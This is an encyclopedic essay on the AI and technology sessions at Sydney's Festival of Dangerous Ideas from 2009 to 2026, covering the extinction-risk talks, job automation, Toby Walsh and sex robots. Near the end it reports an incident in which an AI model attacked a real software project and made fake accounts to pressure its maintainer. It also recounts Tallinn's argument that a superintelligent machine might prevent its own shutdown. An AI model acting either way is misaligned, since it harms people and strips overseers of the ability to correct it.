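# Artificial Intelligence, Technology and the Future at Sydney's Festival of Dangerous Ideas

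## What the festival is and how it works

The Festival of Dangerous Ideas (FODI) is a Sydney festival of talks, panels and art on subjects that people tend to fight over or avoid. The Ethics Centre, a not-for-profit that advises businesses and governments on ethics, founded it with the Sydney Opera House in 2009 and now presents it without the Opera House. The festival has given far more time to religion, sex, war and politics than to technology, but since its early years it has repeatedly included sessions on artificial intelligence, automation, surveillance, human enhancement and human extinction.

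### From the Opera House to Carriageworks

An Anglican parish in central Sydney set up the Ethics Centre in 1989 as the St James Ethics Centre, which soon cut its ties with the church and kept only the name, according to New Matilda's *A Dangerous Idea About The Festival Of Dangerous Ideas* (2014). Simon Longstaff has run the centre since 1991. Its festival began twenty years after the centre was founded. The writer Christopher Hitchens opened the first festival with a talk, "Religion Poisons Everything", and Cardinal George Pell answered in a session, "Without God We Are Nothing".

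The festival returned to the Opera House every year until 2016. In June 2017 the Opera House replaced it with its own event, Antidote, a weekend of activists and artists. Joyce reported in *Sydney Opera House launches ‘Antidote’, an alternative Festival of Dangerous Ideas* (2017) that the curator Danielle Harvey felt eight years had produced "excellent discussion about what's wrong" and that it was time for solutions. The Opera House called the change "a bold evolution" in an announcement that BroadwayWorld published as *ANTIDOTE* (2017).

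The Ethics Centre continued the festival, moving it in 2018 to Cockatoo Island, a former prison and shipyard in Sydney Harbour, with the University of New South Wales (UNSW) as co-presenter. On 16 March 2020, the organisers cancelled the next edition, due at Sydney Town Hall that April, because of COVID-19. They started a series of online conversations in May. The history page on the Festival of Dangerous Ideas website also lists a podcast from this period, *The In-Between*, with sixteen speakers in eight conversations. Live sessions resumed in September 2022 at Carriageworks, an arts centre in former railway workshops, and the festival returned there in 2024 and 2026. The organisers call the 2026 festival their 13th, which is correct only if the cancelled 2020 edition is counted.

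The 2026 festival ran for ten days, from 20 to 30 August, whereas earlier ones had filled a weekend. The organisers' launch release of 30 June, *Cory Doctorow, Pussy Riot’s Maria Alyokhina, Peter Beinart, Glenn Loury* (2026), listed 105 speakers and artists and 115 sessions. A month later, The Ethics Centre's *Tim Minchin headlines Festival of Dangerous Ideas as 2026 program expands* (2026) listed more than 150 people, still in 115 sessions. Minchin, a comedian and songwriter, had replaced the novelist Salman Rushdie, who needed eye surgery. The 115 sessions seem to include film screenings, workshops and tours of museum storerooms as well as talks.

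Tickets pay for 30% of the festival, according to the visitor guide on its website, and donations, grants and partners cover the rest. In 2026 the backers included two New South Wales government agencies and JobLink Plus, an employment-services provider. A patron, Bill Manos, has supported Harvey's post as full-time director since late 2025, as the Centre announced in *Danielle Harvey returns full time as Festival Director, Festival of Dangerous Ideas* (2025).

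### Inside a session

Most sessions last an hour, and several run at once. The Saturday timetable (Festival of Dangerous Ideas, 2026) lists both "Governing in the Age of Stupid" and "How to Start a Cult" at 10 am. Some sessions are solo talks, often with a chair. Minchin had a 75-minute session on the opening night, chaired by Longstaff. Others are panels, usually of three or four speakers. The journalist Peter Hartcher, for example, chaired a philosopher, a reporter and a historian on the appeal of authoritarian regimes.

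The organisers advertise a session with a title, a list of names and a provocative line. For the 2026 panel on AI, the line was "What if the biggest threat isn't artificial intelligence, but belief in it?" This is more a challenge than a thesis, and readers cannot tell from the listing alone which panellists, if any, would defend it.

The visitor guide has rules about queues, refunds and latecomers but none about audience questions, so presumably each session's chair decides. A few formats depend on audience participation. Circle of Chairs is a free group conversation about philosophy, and in 2026 the first Schools Day included "AI Hot Seat", an interactive session for students in Years 9 to 11.

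People buy a ticket for each paid session, with 15% off if they book three or more, and seats are unallocated. In 2018 the organisers also sold a full-day pass, which The Ethics Centre's *In Review* (2018) credited with letting visitors go deeper into the programme than before. Someone who buys a ticket for a talk on robots is probably interested in the subject or the speaker, whereas someone with a day pass may just wander in.

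The people choosing the speakers have changed much less than the festival's venues and partners. Longstaff has co-curated the programme since 2009. Ann Mossop took on the festival after its launch, as the Opera House's head of talks and ideas from 2010 to 2017, then moved to UNSW's Centre for Ideas, from which she co-curated the 2018 edition. Harvey joined in 2011. The festival's history page dates her directorship from that year, but the 2025 announcement of her full-time post counts 2026 as only her fifth edition as director, which suggests she became director in 2018. Festival of Dangerous Ideas' *The People Behind the Ideas* lists all three as current board members of the festival's company, along with Richard Evans, a former chief executive of the Opera House.

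In The Ethics Centre's *8 questions with FODI Festival Director, Danielle Harvey* (2022), Harvey said the team that chooses the festival's program had contacts across the arts, universities, business and politics, and that some members had worked together for more than a decade. Past speakers also tell the team about developments in their fields.

### What the organisers mean by "dangerous"

In *Not all dangerous ideas are made equal*, Harvey (2026) argues that real danger means facing the world as it is and accepting that no single story explains it. She considers the most dangerous ideas to be "the ones we are wilfully ignoring". She has no interest in ideas designed to spread through outrage, old certainties that pass for rebellion, easy answers, or ideas that count as dangerous only because somebody wants to silence them.

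This is a quieter notion of danger than the one Longstaff offered in 2014. openDemocracy quoted him as wanting "to push boundaries to the point where you become extremely uncomfortable". By 2022 Harvey was already talking about "quiet, wicked ideas" that the mainstream media neglect.

Neglect is a hard test to apply, though. The novelist and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow came to the 2026 festival to talk about enshittification, his word for the way online platforms get worse for their users as they put profit first. The organisers promoted him as the man who coined an Australian dictionary's word of the year for 2024, so Australians were already paying some attention to the problem. Harvey could answer that people may know a word and still do nothing about the problem it describes.

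She acknowledges that the festival lacks the resources for some conversations she would like to hold, or the "capacity to manage the backlash they might generate".

In the technology sessions, the dangerous ideas are often claims about the future, and much of the argument depends on a few terms. An existential risk is one that threatens the existence of the whole human species. In remarks published by Concrete Playground, Mossop named it as a theme of the 2014 festival, which included sessions on extinction. Human-level AI means a machine as intelligent as a human across the range of things people do, unlike a program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind, for instance by living far longer or linking brains to computers.

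### Disputes about the festival itself

The biggest row came in June 2014, over a talk planned for that August by Uthman Badar, a spokesman for the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir. It was titled "Honour Killings Are Morally Justified". Honour killings are murders, mostly of women, by relatives who believe the victim has shamed the family. The organisers cancelled the talk that June after a public outcry. Pru Goward, the state's minister for women, called the talk hate speech, as SBS reported in *Honour killings session cancelled by Festival of Dangerous Ideas*. Eman Sharobeen, who ran a health service for immigrant women, feared that the publicity alone could put lives at risk.

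The two presenters gave different reasons for cancelling the talk. Longstaff told reporters that the outrage was too strong for Badar even to open the question for discussion, according to an agency story carried by IOL. The Opera House said that "a line has been crossed" and that the title had given the wrong impression of what Badar intended to discuss.

Badar said he had proposed a talk on Islam and secular liberalism, but the organisers insisted on honour killings as the topic, and he accepted both their topic and their title. Longstaff said he had been arguing for a talk on the subject for six years, which fits Badar's account. Badar said his argument was about how Western countries impose liberal values on others, and he called the idea that he would advocate honour killings ludicrous. Nobody at the festival heard the talk, and Badar suggested renaming the event the "Festival of relatively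 dangerous ideas". The public judged the talk by its title, and the episode is a good warning against judging other sessions by their listings.

The second complaint of 2014 was about The Ethics Centre's board. On 11 August an anonymous group published an open letter asking two members of Pussy Riot, the Russian protest punk group, to withdraw from the festival. Jim Molan, a retired general on the Centre's board, was the government's paid envoy for Operation Sovereign Borders, its policy against asylum seekers who arrive by boat. Douglas Sneddon, the board's former treasurer, sat on the board of Transfield Services, which helped run Australia's offshore detention camps on Nauru and Manus Island. Sneddon had left his last post with the Centre in July. Lentin (2014) supported the letter in *Should Pussy Riot Boycott the Festival of Dangerous Ideas?*

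Longstaff had already responded to these objections in an interview with New Matilda in early July. He thought it wrong to sum up a person's character by a single association, and he could imagine a company taking on detention work with good intentions. When the interviewers asked if Transfield had such motives, he said he did not know because he had not discussed it with the company. He also stressed that the board takes no positions in ethical debates and that editorial matters are his job.

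That last point is a fair answer to anyone who suspects the directors of shaping the programme, but it doesn't address the letter's objection that the Centre relied on "manufactured controversy" while playing down its directors' part in detention. Longstaff later added by email that the Centre's members would not re-elect a director who denied the basic dignity of any group of people. Pussy Riot still came, and The Music reported in *Pussy Riot Liken Detention Centres To Russian Prisons* that Nadya Tolokonnikova compared Australia's detention camps on stage to what was happening in Russia. The festival therefore at least gave the critics' case a large audience. Her bandmate Maria Alyokhina was on the programme again in 2026.

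Others have found the festival too tame. Crikey, writing about the Badar affair, mocked an audience whose "carefully cultivated ennui" takes a lot to jolt. Cassandra Wilkinson, who had spoken at the first festival, discussed the charge of "radical chic" in the Centre for Independent Studies' *Freedom can cure dangerous ideas*. She thought it a reasonable reaction to the Badar talk but unfair to guests such as Rushdie and Pussy Riot, who had spent years in hiding or in prison for their words. Her more fundamental objection was that a genuinely dangerous idea cannot exist in a country with free speech, where the worst that usually happens to a thinker is ridicule.

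Harvey's 2026 essay comes closest to a reply. It uses "dangerous" to mean a threat to the listener's settled view of the world, whereas Wilkinson meant danger to the speaker. Harvey's definition can include a legal talk in a comfortable hall, but it can also include almost any good lecture.

A festival can also go stale by inviting people who resemble one another. Harvey says she brings thinkers together "not because they all agree, but because they don't", and on politics the 2026 programme is reasonably consistent with that, since the conservative columnist Greg Sheridan shared a panel with the progressive commentator Amy Remeikis. But finding speakers through colleagues and past guests works against this variety. On AI, the festival has put Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW, on the programme of every in-person edition since 2018.

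### Evidence of public reaction

The festival has few reliable attendance figures, despite its age. UNSW, a co-presenter, reported in celebrating the 2018 event that tickets had sold out and 16,500 people had come to Cockatoo Island over two days. That figure combines 31 sessions, so it doesn't show how many people came for the ones on AI. Harvey reported that the 2020 online programme had 10,000 live viewers and another 15,000 within days. By July 2022 the archive talks had more than 165,000 podcast listens, though a listen can be as short as two minutes. The Centre's wrap-up, *5 things we learnt from Festival of Dangerous Ideas 2026* (2026), counts venues and sessions but gives no attendance figure.

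Doctorow's solo talk sold out before the 2026 festival opened, and Service95 (2026) reported that most of the main programme had too. This is decent evidence that people wanted to hear Doctorow, but it is weaker without knowing the size of the room, and it doesn't show whether the audience agreed with him.

Press coverage needs careful reading because much of it is published before anyone has spoken. The Curb's opening-day article, *Sydney unearths the uncomfortable as Festival of Dangerous Ideas opens*, repeats whole passages of The Ethics Centre's July release. The AU Review's *The 2026 Festival of Dangerous Ideas asks the questions* (2026) is a favourable preview. Hostile coverage, like that of June 2014, is better evidence of what offended people, but it follows scandal, so a thoughtful panel on automation may receive no press coverage.

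Recordings are the best evidence of what speakers argued, and they sometimes capture the audience's response. The organisers record only selected sessions, which they release on YouTube, podcast services and their own website, so a listing may be the only record of the others. To find out whether a session changed anyone's mind, someone would have to survey the audience before and after. Neither UNSW's report on 2018 nor the Centre's wrap-up of 2026 cites a survey. The closest thing is Mossop's impression that most visitors to Cockatoo Island stayed for an extended session and saw speakers they didn't already know.

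## Robots, surveillance and human extinction at the Opera House, 2009 to 2016

Records of the technology sessions from the Opera House years are uneven, and several sessions are known only from a name on a speaker list. The most important were two in August 2014 on human extinction, where two founders of a Cambridge research centre came to argue that technology, including AI, could end the species. The festival had covered military robots in 2010.

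### Drones, hackers and gods

The political scientist P. W. Singer appeared in 2010 with Rory Medcalf of the Lowy Institute, a Sydney foreign-policy think tank. According to the summary accompanying *The Future Rules of War*, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's clip from the session, Singer complained that war fought by remote console, thousands of kilometres from the fighting, had lost the gravity its horrors once gave it. He called the results "YouTube wars" and gave the example of Pakistan, where American drones were carrying out regular air strikes that nobody called a war.

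According to the summary, drones were also making five times as many strikes in Pakistan as there had been in Kosovo a decade earlier. That can't be true of the whole Kosovo campaign, since NATO flew thousands of strike missions in 1999 and American drones hit Pakistan a little over a hundred times in 2010. Singer may have meant the campaign's opening days. His argument doesn't depend on the number, because it is about how easily a country can fight a war without thinking of it as one. The title of another clip from the session, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's *Predator Drones Move from Military to Civilian Vigilantes*, suggests that he also expected drones to spread beyond armies, which has since happened.

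Jason Silva, a filmmaker and television personality, was much more hopeful in his 2012 Concert Hall keynote, *We are the Gods Now*. The notice for the talk promises "infectious optimism" and likens him to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who expects people to merge with their machines. That comparison puts Silva close to transhumanism, though the notice is purely promotional and gives no testable argument.

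Surveillance and the politics of the internet have left even less of a record. Davern (2014) recalled in *The Five Best Things to See at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas* that Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, was a guest in 2011. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, was on the 2013 speaker list, and Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, was on the 2016 list. In 2015 the academic Gabriella Coleman gave a talk on the hacker activists of Anonymous and joined a panel on "Cybersexism", according to Concrete Playground's *Festival of Dangerous Ideas Announces Huge 2015 Lineup*.

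### The extinction sessions of August 2014

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Huw Price was then professor of philosophy at Cambridge. With the cosmologist Martin Rees, they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which concentrates on dangers to humanity from technology.

On 30 August Tallinn joined a panel with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert and the scientist Tim Flannery. The brochure text in *The End of the World as We Know It*, an entry in the Australian live performance database AusStage, describes them as "brilliant optimists and pessimists". Half the panel came from the environmental side, as Kolbert had just published *The Sixth Extinction* and Flannery led the Climate Council. The recording, *The End Of The World As We Know It*, runs for about an hour. Its blurb contrasts a future of peace and conquered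 disease with one in which people have destroyed the web of life, followed by the question of whether anyone has to think in such extremes.

The second session, "We are Risking our Existence", was held on 31 August. AusStage confirms the title and date but lists no speakers. They were presumably Price and Tallinn, because CSER linked to both sessions in a notice announcing that the two men would speak that weekend "to an audience of thousands". According to the notice, the talks would claim that humanity's survival is in its own hands, that this may be the most dangerous century in the earth's history, and that people owe future generations far more than they may realise.

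Press interest beforehand was modest. Davern's five picks from the 2014 programme did not include either extinction session. They included Pussy Riot, Salman Rushdie on television and an already sold-out panel on whether cat videos will save journalism.

No transcript is available of what Tallinn and Price said that weekend, so their reasoning is easiest to follow in two slightly older pieces, a newspaper article about a talk Tallinn gave at the University of Sydney in 2012 and an essay by Price from January 2013. Either man may have put things differently at the Opera House.

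### Why it is dangerous to be second

Tallinn's 2012 talk presented a model that CSER calls the "Intelligence Stairway". Estonian World's *Rise of The Machines* reprints an article about the talk from the Melbourne newspaper *The Age*. Because brains consist of atoms, and atoms obey simple laws, Tallinn saw no reason in principle why a computer couldn't do whatever a person does. Computers had already overtaken people at chess and a few other things, which he took as evidence that they could become better programmers too. Since software already drove most technological progress, he argued, such computers would take over that progress, including their own improvement.

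Tallinn's step from chess to programming was the weak part of his argument in 2012, because a chess program searches for moves in a closed game and can't write code. But his guess has held up better than his reason for it. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

Tallinn then turned to gorillas, saying, "It really sucks to be the number two intelligent species on this planet." Gorillas are heading for extinction although no one is conspiring against them. People are rearranging the planet for their own purposes, replacing forests with cities. A machine more capable than people could drive them to extinction in the same way, without malice.

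The analogy shows what a more capable species can do to a weaker one, but not what goals a machine would have. Gorillas did not design humans, whereas people will at least try to choose their machines' goals. Tallinn argued that choosing well is hard. Suppose engineers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it measures happiness by counting smiles. The easiest solution is to sedate everyone and fix their faces in a grin. He thought this would be worse than extinction because people would be alive but have no control over their future.

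Engineers normally handle such mistakes by building a first version, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Tallinn thought this method would fail here, because fixing the first version means turning it off, and a machine smarter than its makers may not let them. This is probably the most important step in his argument, because if people could reliably switch off a bad version, the smile problem would be expensive but not catastrophic. Tallinn didn't oppose the technology itself, and he said that a superintelligence "actively on your side" could solve any problem quickly.

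### Price's mountain

In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) says he got involved after sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price had not seen a strong case for being quite so pessimistic, and he added that Tallinn wasn't always that gloomy either. Price's own argument is more careful and rests on three propositions.

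Price's first point was that biological accidents determined the level and shape of human intelligence. A brain must fit through a birth canal and run on roughly 1,000 calories a day, and it had to evolve from what was there before. His second point was that this intelligence explains why humans dominate their environment, and that it has hardly changed in thousands of years. He compared it to Mount Fuji, with people living on the peak for hundreds of generations. His third point was that technology will probably get around the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that do the same things faster and better. In his comparison, the mountain would then start to move, or higher ones would rise beside it. Price saw no compelling grounds for confidence that people would come through this reasonably well.

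He expected most resistance to the third proposition. Some critics say that nobody knows what intelligence is, so it makes no sense to predict more of it. Price replied, "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." What it does is control the environment, and a machine might do that better than people whatever name anyone gives to the ability. Other critics say that computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. Price was willing to suppose so, but a machine with the dull goal of making IKEA furniture could still work out that it would make far more by seizing resources people need to live. (Toby Walsh, later a regular at the festival, considers incompetence the greater danger.)

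Price disagreed with those who thought human-level AI was impossible. He argued that the brain is there to inspect, so anyone who understands how it works knows, at least in principle, how to build an artificial one. He then asked how far the sceptics thought machines could get, such as to the level of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to name what biology does next that no machine could do, and Price had no idea what that could be.

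These are good replies to anyone who says it can't happen, but they are much less useful for judging how likely it is, or when it might happen. Price admitted he had no great expertise in AI, and mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who found the AI risk far-fetched and worried more about designer bacteria.

### This century and the people after it

The claim about the most dangerous century depends on comparing natural and man-made risks. Asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions could wipe people out, but Price considered these dangers fairly well studied and fairly small. They threatened every earlier century about as much as this one, and humanity survived. Powerful new technology adds dangers that humanity has no long record of surviving. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, the abstract of a lecture that Price, Rees and Tallinn gave six months before the festival, says that the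 greatest threats of the coming century come from "our own technological developments" and that a species that avoids them will gain enormous benefits.

This is plausible as a claim about human history. CSER's notice extended the claim to the earth's history, which is an overstatement because an asteroid killed off most of the dinosaurs.

Price used a seat belt analogy, which he took from Tallinn, to make the point about future generations. Wearing a seat belt makes sense even when an accident is unlikely and belts occasionally do harm. He wrote that a poorly organised committee is driving humanity through unfamiliar country, with all the children in the back. The older passengers may have little to lose, but the choice isn't only theirs. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which is why people at CSER treat it as far worse than a disaster that kills most people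 but leaves survivors to rebuild.

Someone could reject that last step and say that people who never exist don't miss anything. The festival had a session with roughly that title, and AusStage's *Human Existence Doesn't Matter (and What is it Anyhow?)* lists Price on it with the philosophers Rebecca Newberger Goldstein and Francesca Minerva. After the Badar affair, it would be rash to attribute the title to any of the three.

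### Pinker's reply

Pinker told the panel of 30 August that he was "skeptical of existential risk as an important topic". He gave two reasons.

His first was the record of earlier prophets. He said apocalyptic thinking goes back at least to the Book of Revelation, and people always expect the newest technology to bring about the end. In the 1930s they feared that aeroplanes would spray poison gas over the whole earth. In his own youth, some scientists had said nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was certain. People also feared polywater, a supposed form of water that would turn the oceans to goo, and later tiny robots that would eat every living thing. Such threats are easy to imagine, and he thought they often reflect people's anxieties more than the world.

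His other reason was that hunger, disease, war and genocide kill people every day, and he would rather work on those "sub-existential threats" than on far-fetched scenarios about the extinction of all 7.2 billion people then alive. Similarly, he wanted people to treat climate change as a solvable problem, not as a punishment for sinful ways.

The historical argument is weaker than it sounds. Any species that can look back on its history will find that every past prediction of its extinction was wrong, because extinct species cannot look back. The absence of a nuclear war also does not show that the danger was small, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close enough that luck seems to have helped prevent one. The historical record does show that people who call a catastrophe certain are bad forecasters, but Price never said that the one he warned of was certain.

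Pinker's objection still exposed a weakness in Price's argument. Price reasons that nobody can rule the disaster out and that the stakes are immense, but the same could have been said of polywater. Distinguishing the two cases requires examining their mechanisms. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. No similar finding has undermined Price's mechanism, which is that intelligence gave humans control of their environment and machines may become more intelligent than humans.

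Pinker's phrase about the last of the 7.2 billion makes extinction sound like the death of a few people, when it means that everyone dies. His better argument about priorities is that present suffering is certain and a machine catastrophe isn't. How strong this argument is depends on the probability of catastrophe, on which the two sides hadn't agreed. Pinker explained his doubts about AI the next year in an answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He agreed that an artificial system could in principle "duplicate and exceed the powers of the human mind", but he didn't expect it to happen in practice.

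By 2026, some senior staff at the companies building the most capable systems shared this worry. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. His estimate is one researcher's judgement, not a consensus.

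### Martin Ford and the missing jobs

In September 2015 the festival turned to a more immediate danger, the loss of jobs to machines. The Ethics Centre's *FODI 2015* lists "the rise of the robots" among that year's subjects. The phrase comes from a book by Martin Ford, a Californian software developer who expected AI and automation to destroy jobs on a huge scale, including white-collar ones. O'Brien (2015) introduced him that June, in *Martin Ford, on the robots coming for your job*, with a warning to white-collar office workers.

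Ford's deeper worry was that an economy that sheds workers loses purchasing power, because workers are also the people who buy things. *The Rise of the Robots* (2015), an account of a talk he gave in London the same month as the festival, includes his example of an entrepreneur who may be as rich as 1,000 consumers but doesn't need 1,000 cars or 1,000 dinners. Ford welcomed the end of dull and dangerous work, but he thought that in the decades ahead governments might have to separate income from jobs and guarantee everyone a minimum income.

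In Sydney he also sat on a panel, "Technophilia", with the neuroscientist Marc Lewis. Marc Fennell chaired the discussion, which was advertised as being about addiction to technology. Lewis defended video games as a way to learn life skills. Bhatt, who had a free ticket from the sponsor Intel, wrote in *Techophilia* that the discussion wandered. It covered living forever and whether to program ethics into robots, and Ford said that military robots had already broken Isaac Asimov's fictional law against harming humans. Bhatt enjoyed the part towards the end about whether people are addicted to their jobs.

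Another audience member's blog post, *Festival of Dangerous Ideas 2015* (2015), calls the panel "rather boring" apart from a brief disagreement between Ford and Lewis, and "certainly not dangerous", although the blogger went home with Ford's book. Junkee's *Not A Lot Of Danger, But Definitely Some Ideas* made a similar complaint about the 2016 festival, joking that little danger was likely in a hall full of property investors. In *Robot Opera*, Crittenden (2015) used Ford's warning in October 2015 to introduce a show in which the public could dance with eight robots.

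Eleven years later, Ford looks right to have worried about white-collar jobs but, so far, wrong about the scale of the losses. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Total employment has therefore grown, which does not fit the "jobless future" of Ford's subtitle. However, he was talking about decades, and the new jobs may not pay as well as the lost ones.

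The report names AI only as a possible cause. In April 2023 ChatGPT had been out for five months and few offices had reorganised around it, so AI can't explain much of the start of the decline. It could explain more of the later decline, when the models were far better at office work.

The report traces the gap to workers who were never hired. Employers have mostly not been firing people, so the lack of hiring is easy to miss. Ford told O'Brien in 2015 that he worried most about his daughter and her generation. She was seven then and would be about 18 now.

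## Human-level AI, sex robots and social media, 2018 to 2022

Much of the 2018 programme, the first on Cockatoo Island, was about technology. UNSW, the new co-presenter, was already running a series of public events called the Grand Challenge on Living with 21st Century Technology, and several festival sessions were also part of that series. They included Toby Walsh's talk on human-level AI, a panel on sex robots and two sessions on privacy and attention. In another, "Fight the Fear", four UNSW researchers gave short talks on subjects such as AI and nanoparticles and how to avoid panicking about them, as UNSW (2018) reported.

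### Toby Walsh and the year 2062

In his talk, "The end of the world (as we know it)", Walsh said he expected machines to be as intelligent as people by 2062. He told Baku magazine that he had asked 300 colleagues when this would happen, and 2062 was the median of their answers. He settled on 2062 as the title of his book when he realised that his daughter would then be the age he was at the time.

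The median of 300 answers is better than one professor's hunch, but it doesn't show how much the answers varied. Building AI systems also doesn't make someone good at forecasting them.

UNSW advertised the talk as being about the end of equality, politics, the West "and maybe, the end of us", but Walsh was calmer. He discussed Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to UNSW's report, he thought people were right to be angry about the theft but had given too little attention to the firm's use of the data to manipulate voters. (Researchers still dispute whether it swayed many.) He expected the data to become more intimate. "You can lie about your digital preferences, but you can't lie about your heartbeat," he said. Smartwatches already recorded people's heartbeats, often under terms that gave the wearer no ownership of the record,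 and an advertiser could learn from a pulse what someone would never admit.

Walsh predicted that fully autonomous weapons would bring a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. His main worry was who would be responsible for what they did. A machine has no moral compass, feels no pain and can't be punished, so the law would have to hold a person to account, and he saw no simple way of deciding whom. He had signed a 2017 open letter asking the United Nations to ban such weapons.

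In *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018), a UNSW release about the book, he warned that AI was disrupting jobs and that programmers might build racism and sexism into algorithms without noticing. But he told Time Out that embracing technology was the only hope of dealing with problems like inequality and climate change. He called himself a pessimist in the short term and an optimist in the long term.

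Walsh could hold both views because he rejected technological determinism, the idea that technology takes its own course and society has to adapt. He wanted "societal determinism" instead, with society pushing back and changing the technology. This is a useful correction to talk of an unstoppable future, but it makes society sound like a single decision-maker, when a government that bans autonomous weapons still has to worry about a neighbour that doesn't. His view is also a little at odds with naming a year for human-level AI, since society's choices could bring it forward or delay it.

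Eight years later, 2062 looks too late. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, whose combined forecasts implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Even that survey is now old, and AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

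The models are still better at some tasks than others. Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In Artificial Analysis's test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at simulated tasks. These gaps matter, but they are unlikely to last another 36 years.

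Walsh's claim about obedience has aged worse. Before the festival he told Time Out that people had been misled about robots taking over, because robots want nothing for themselves and "do exactly what we tell them to". In *Three unusual lessons to learn at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas*, Gee thought readers could probably take a professor of AI at his word. Yet according to UNSW's account of the talk, AI learns from examples, so its surroundings shape its behaviour more than its programmer does. Such a machine may well do things nobody told it to do.

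In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a July test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This behavior is hard to reconcile with exact obedience, though it doesn't show that the model had desires.

The other half of Walsh's position holds up better. He said he feared incompetence more than malevolence, meaning that people would give a machine a task without thinking through how it would interact with a complicated world. His example on stage was Facebook, which its engineers had optimised for attention rather than good political debate. This is close to the extinction argument of 2014, because Jaan Tallinn's machine that fixes people's faces in a grin isn't malevolent either. The two arguments differ on whether people will get the chance to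 correct the mistake.

Ann Mossop recalled that Walsh "unleashed a drone". UNSW, his employer, called him an AI "rock star". The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) then put him on its television debate programme *Q&A*, recorded at the university, so the subject also reached people who had not been to the festival. UNSW claimed 16,500 visitors for the whole weekend, but that figure needs correcting because the Ethics Centre gave the same number as seats, and one person with a day pass could fill several.

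### Would sex robots reduce harm?

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, the sexologist Nikki Goldstein and the criminologist Xanthe Mallett spoke on the panel "Sex robots have no taboos", which the ABC science journalist Natasha Mitchell chaired. In its notice, *Sex robots have no taboos*, the UNSW Centre for Ideas asked whether the robots might make sex safer by meeting demand that would otherwise fall on vulnerable people, or whether child-like robots and robots with a "resistance" setting would normalise abuse.

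Goldstein argued that sexuality is so varied that an unusual desire isn't wrong. Brooks suggested that sex robots could lead the next sexual revolution and make people more relaxed about sex. All three agreed that the robots would help some people who struggle with physical or social intimacy, according to UNSW's *Sex with robots*.

Mallett agreed about that benefit but was much more worried about what owners would learn. A robot can't say no, so its owner might get used to a partner without boundaries. She was most concerned about child-like robots. A manufacturer had suggested that they could reduce offences against children, but she told Time Out that there was no evidence of this. She thought they might increase such offences.

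The disagreement is about whether using a sex robot replaces a harmful act or serves as practice for it. Both are plausible, and in 2018 there was little evidence for either. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist who gave a separate talk at the university, said in UNSW Grand Challenges' *The Rise of Sex Robots* that she had never found evidence that the robots lead to violence against women. With so few robots in use, though, even a real effect would be hard to detect.

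This seems a reasonable argument for leaving owners of adult-like robots alone. It is much weaker for child-like robots, because children are harmed if the manufacturer is wrong. Australia's parliament chose caution in 2019 and made it a crime to possess a child-like sex doll.

A few weeks after the festival, UNSW hosted a harsher critic, Kathleen Richardson, the founder of the Campaign Against Sex Robots. She argued that a relationship has to be mutual, so nobody can have one with an artefact. She wanted a law against making robots seem like people. She also objected that many of the dolls looked young and portrayed women as property. Her point about mutuality is a good reason not to call a person's bond with a robot a relationship, but people will still get attached to things that can't love them back.

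Since then, companion chatbots have spread much faster than robots with bodies. Walsh's view was closer to this outcome than the panel's title was. He thought the only Hollywood film that had got AI right was *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

This was among the better publicised sessions, because Gee made the robots one of the three lessons in the Time Out preview and Goldstein joined Walsh on *Q&A*. UNSW reported that Brooks warned the audience to beware the free sexbot, presumably because its maker would have to earn money from the owner in some other way.

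### What Google knows

Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, a former Google data scientist, thought that collecting people's secrets had a good side. His talk, "Everybody lies (except the internet)", was about the gap between what people tell each other and what they type into a search box. He told Time Out that few people tell a pollster they are racist, but many search for racist jokes. Wives describe their husbands as the best and as their best friend on social media, but as jerks on Google. Searches about anxiety or suicidal thoughts might help doctors reach people who are too ashamed to ask for treatment.

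The method is clever and catches things that surveys miss, but a search doesn't necessarily show what a person thinks. Someone may look up a racist joke because a colleague told one. Search data is also biased towards worries and complaints, because a woman who is happy with her husband has no reason to ask Google about him. Social media is biased towards boasting, so comparing the two is more informative than believing either.

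The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had a darker view of the same industry. In her solo session, "Our attention has been stolen", she argued that technology companies design addictive products to hold people's attention, which is more valuable than their personal data, and sell it to the highest bidder. The UNSW Centre for Ideas' notice, *Our attention has been stolen*, traces a line from poker machines, a familiar sight in Sydney pubs, to smartphones. She also repeated the old warning that anyone who isn't paying for the technology is the product, which is probably what Brooks had in mind about the free sexbot.

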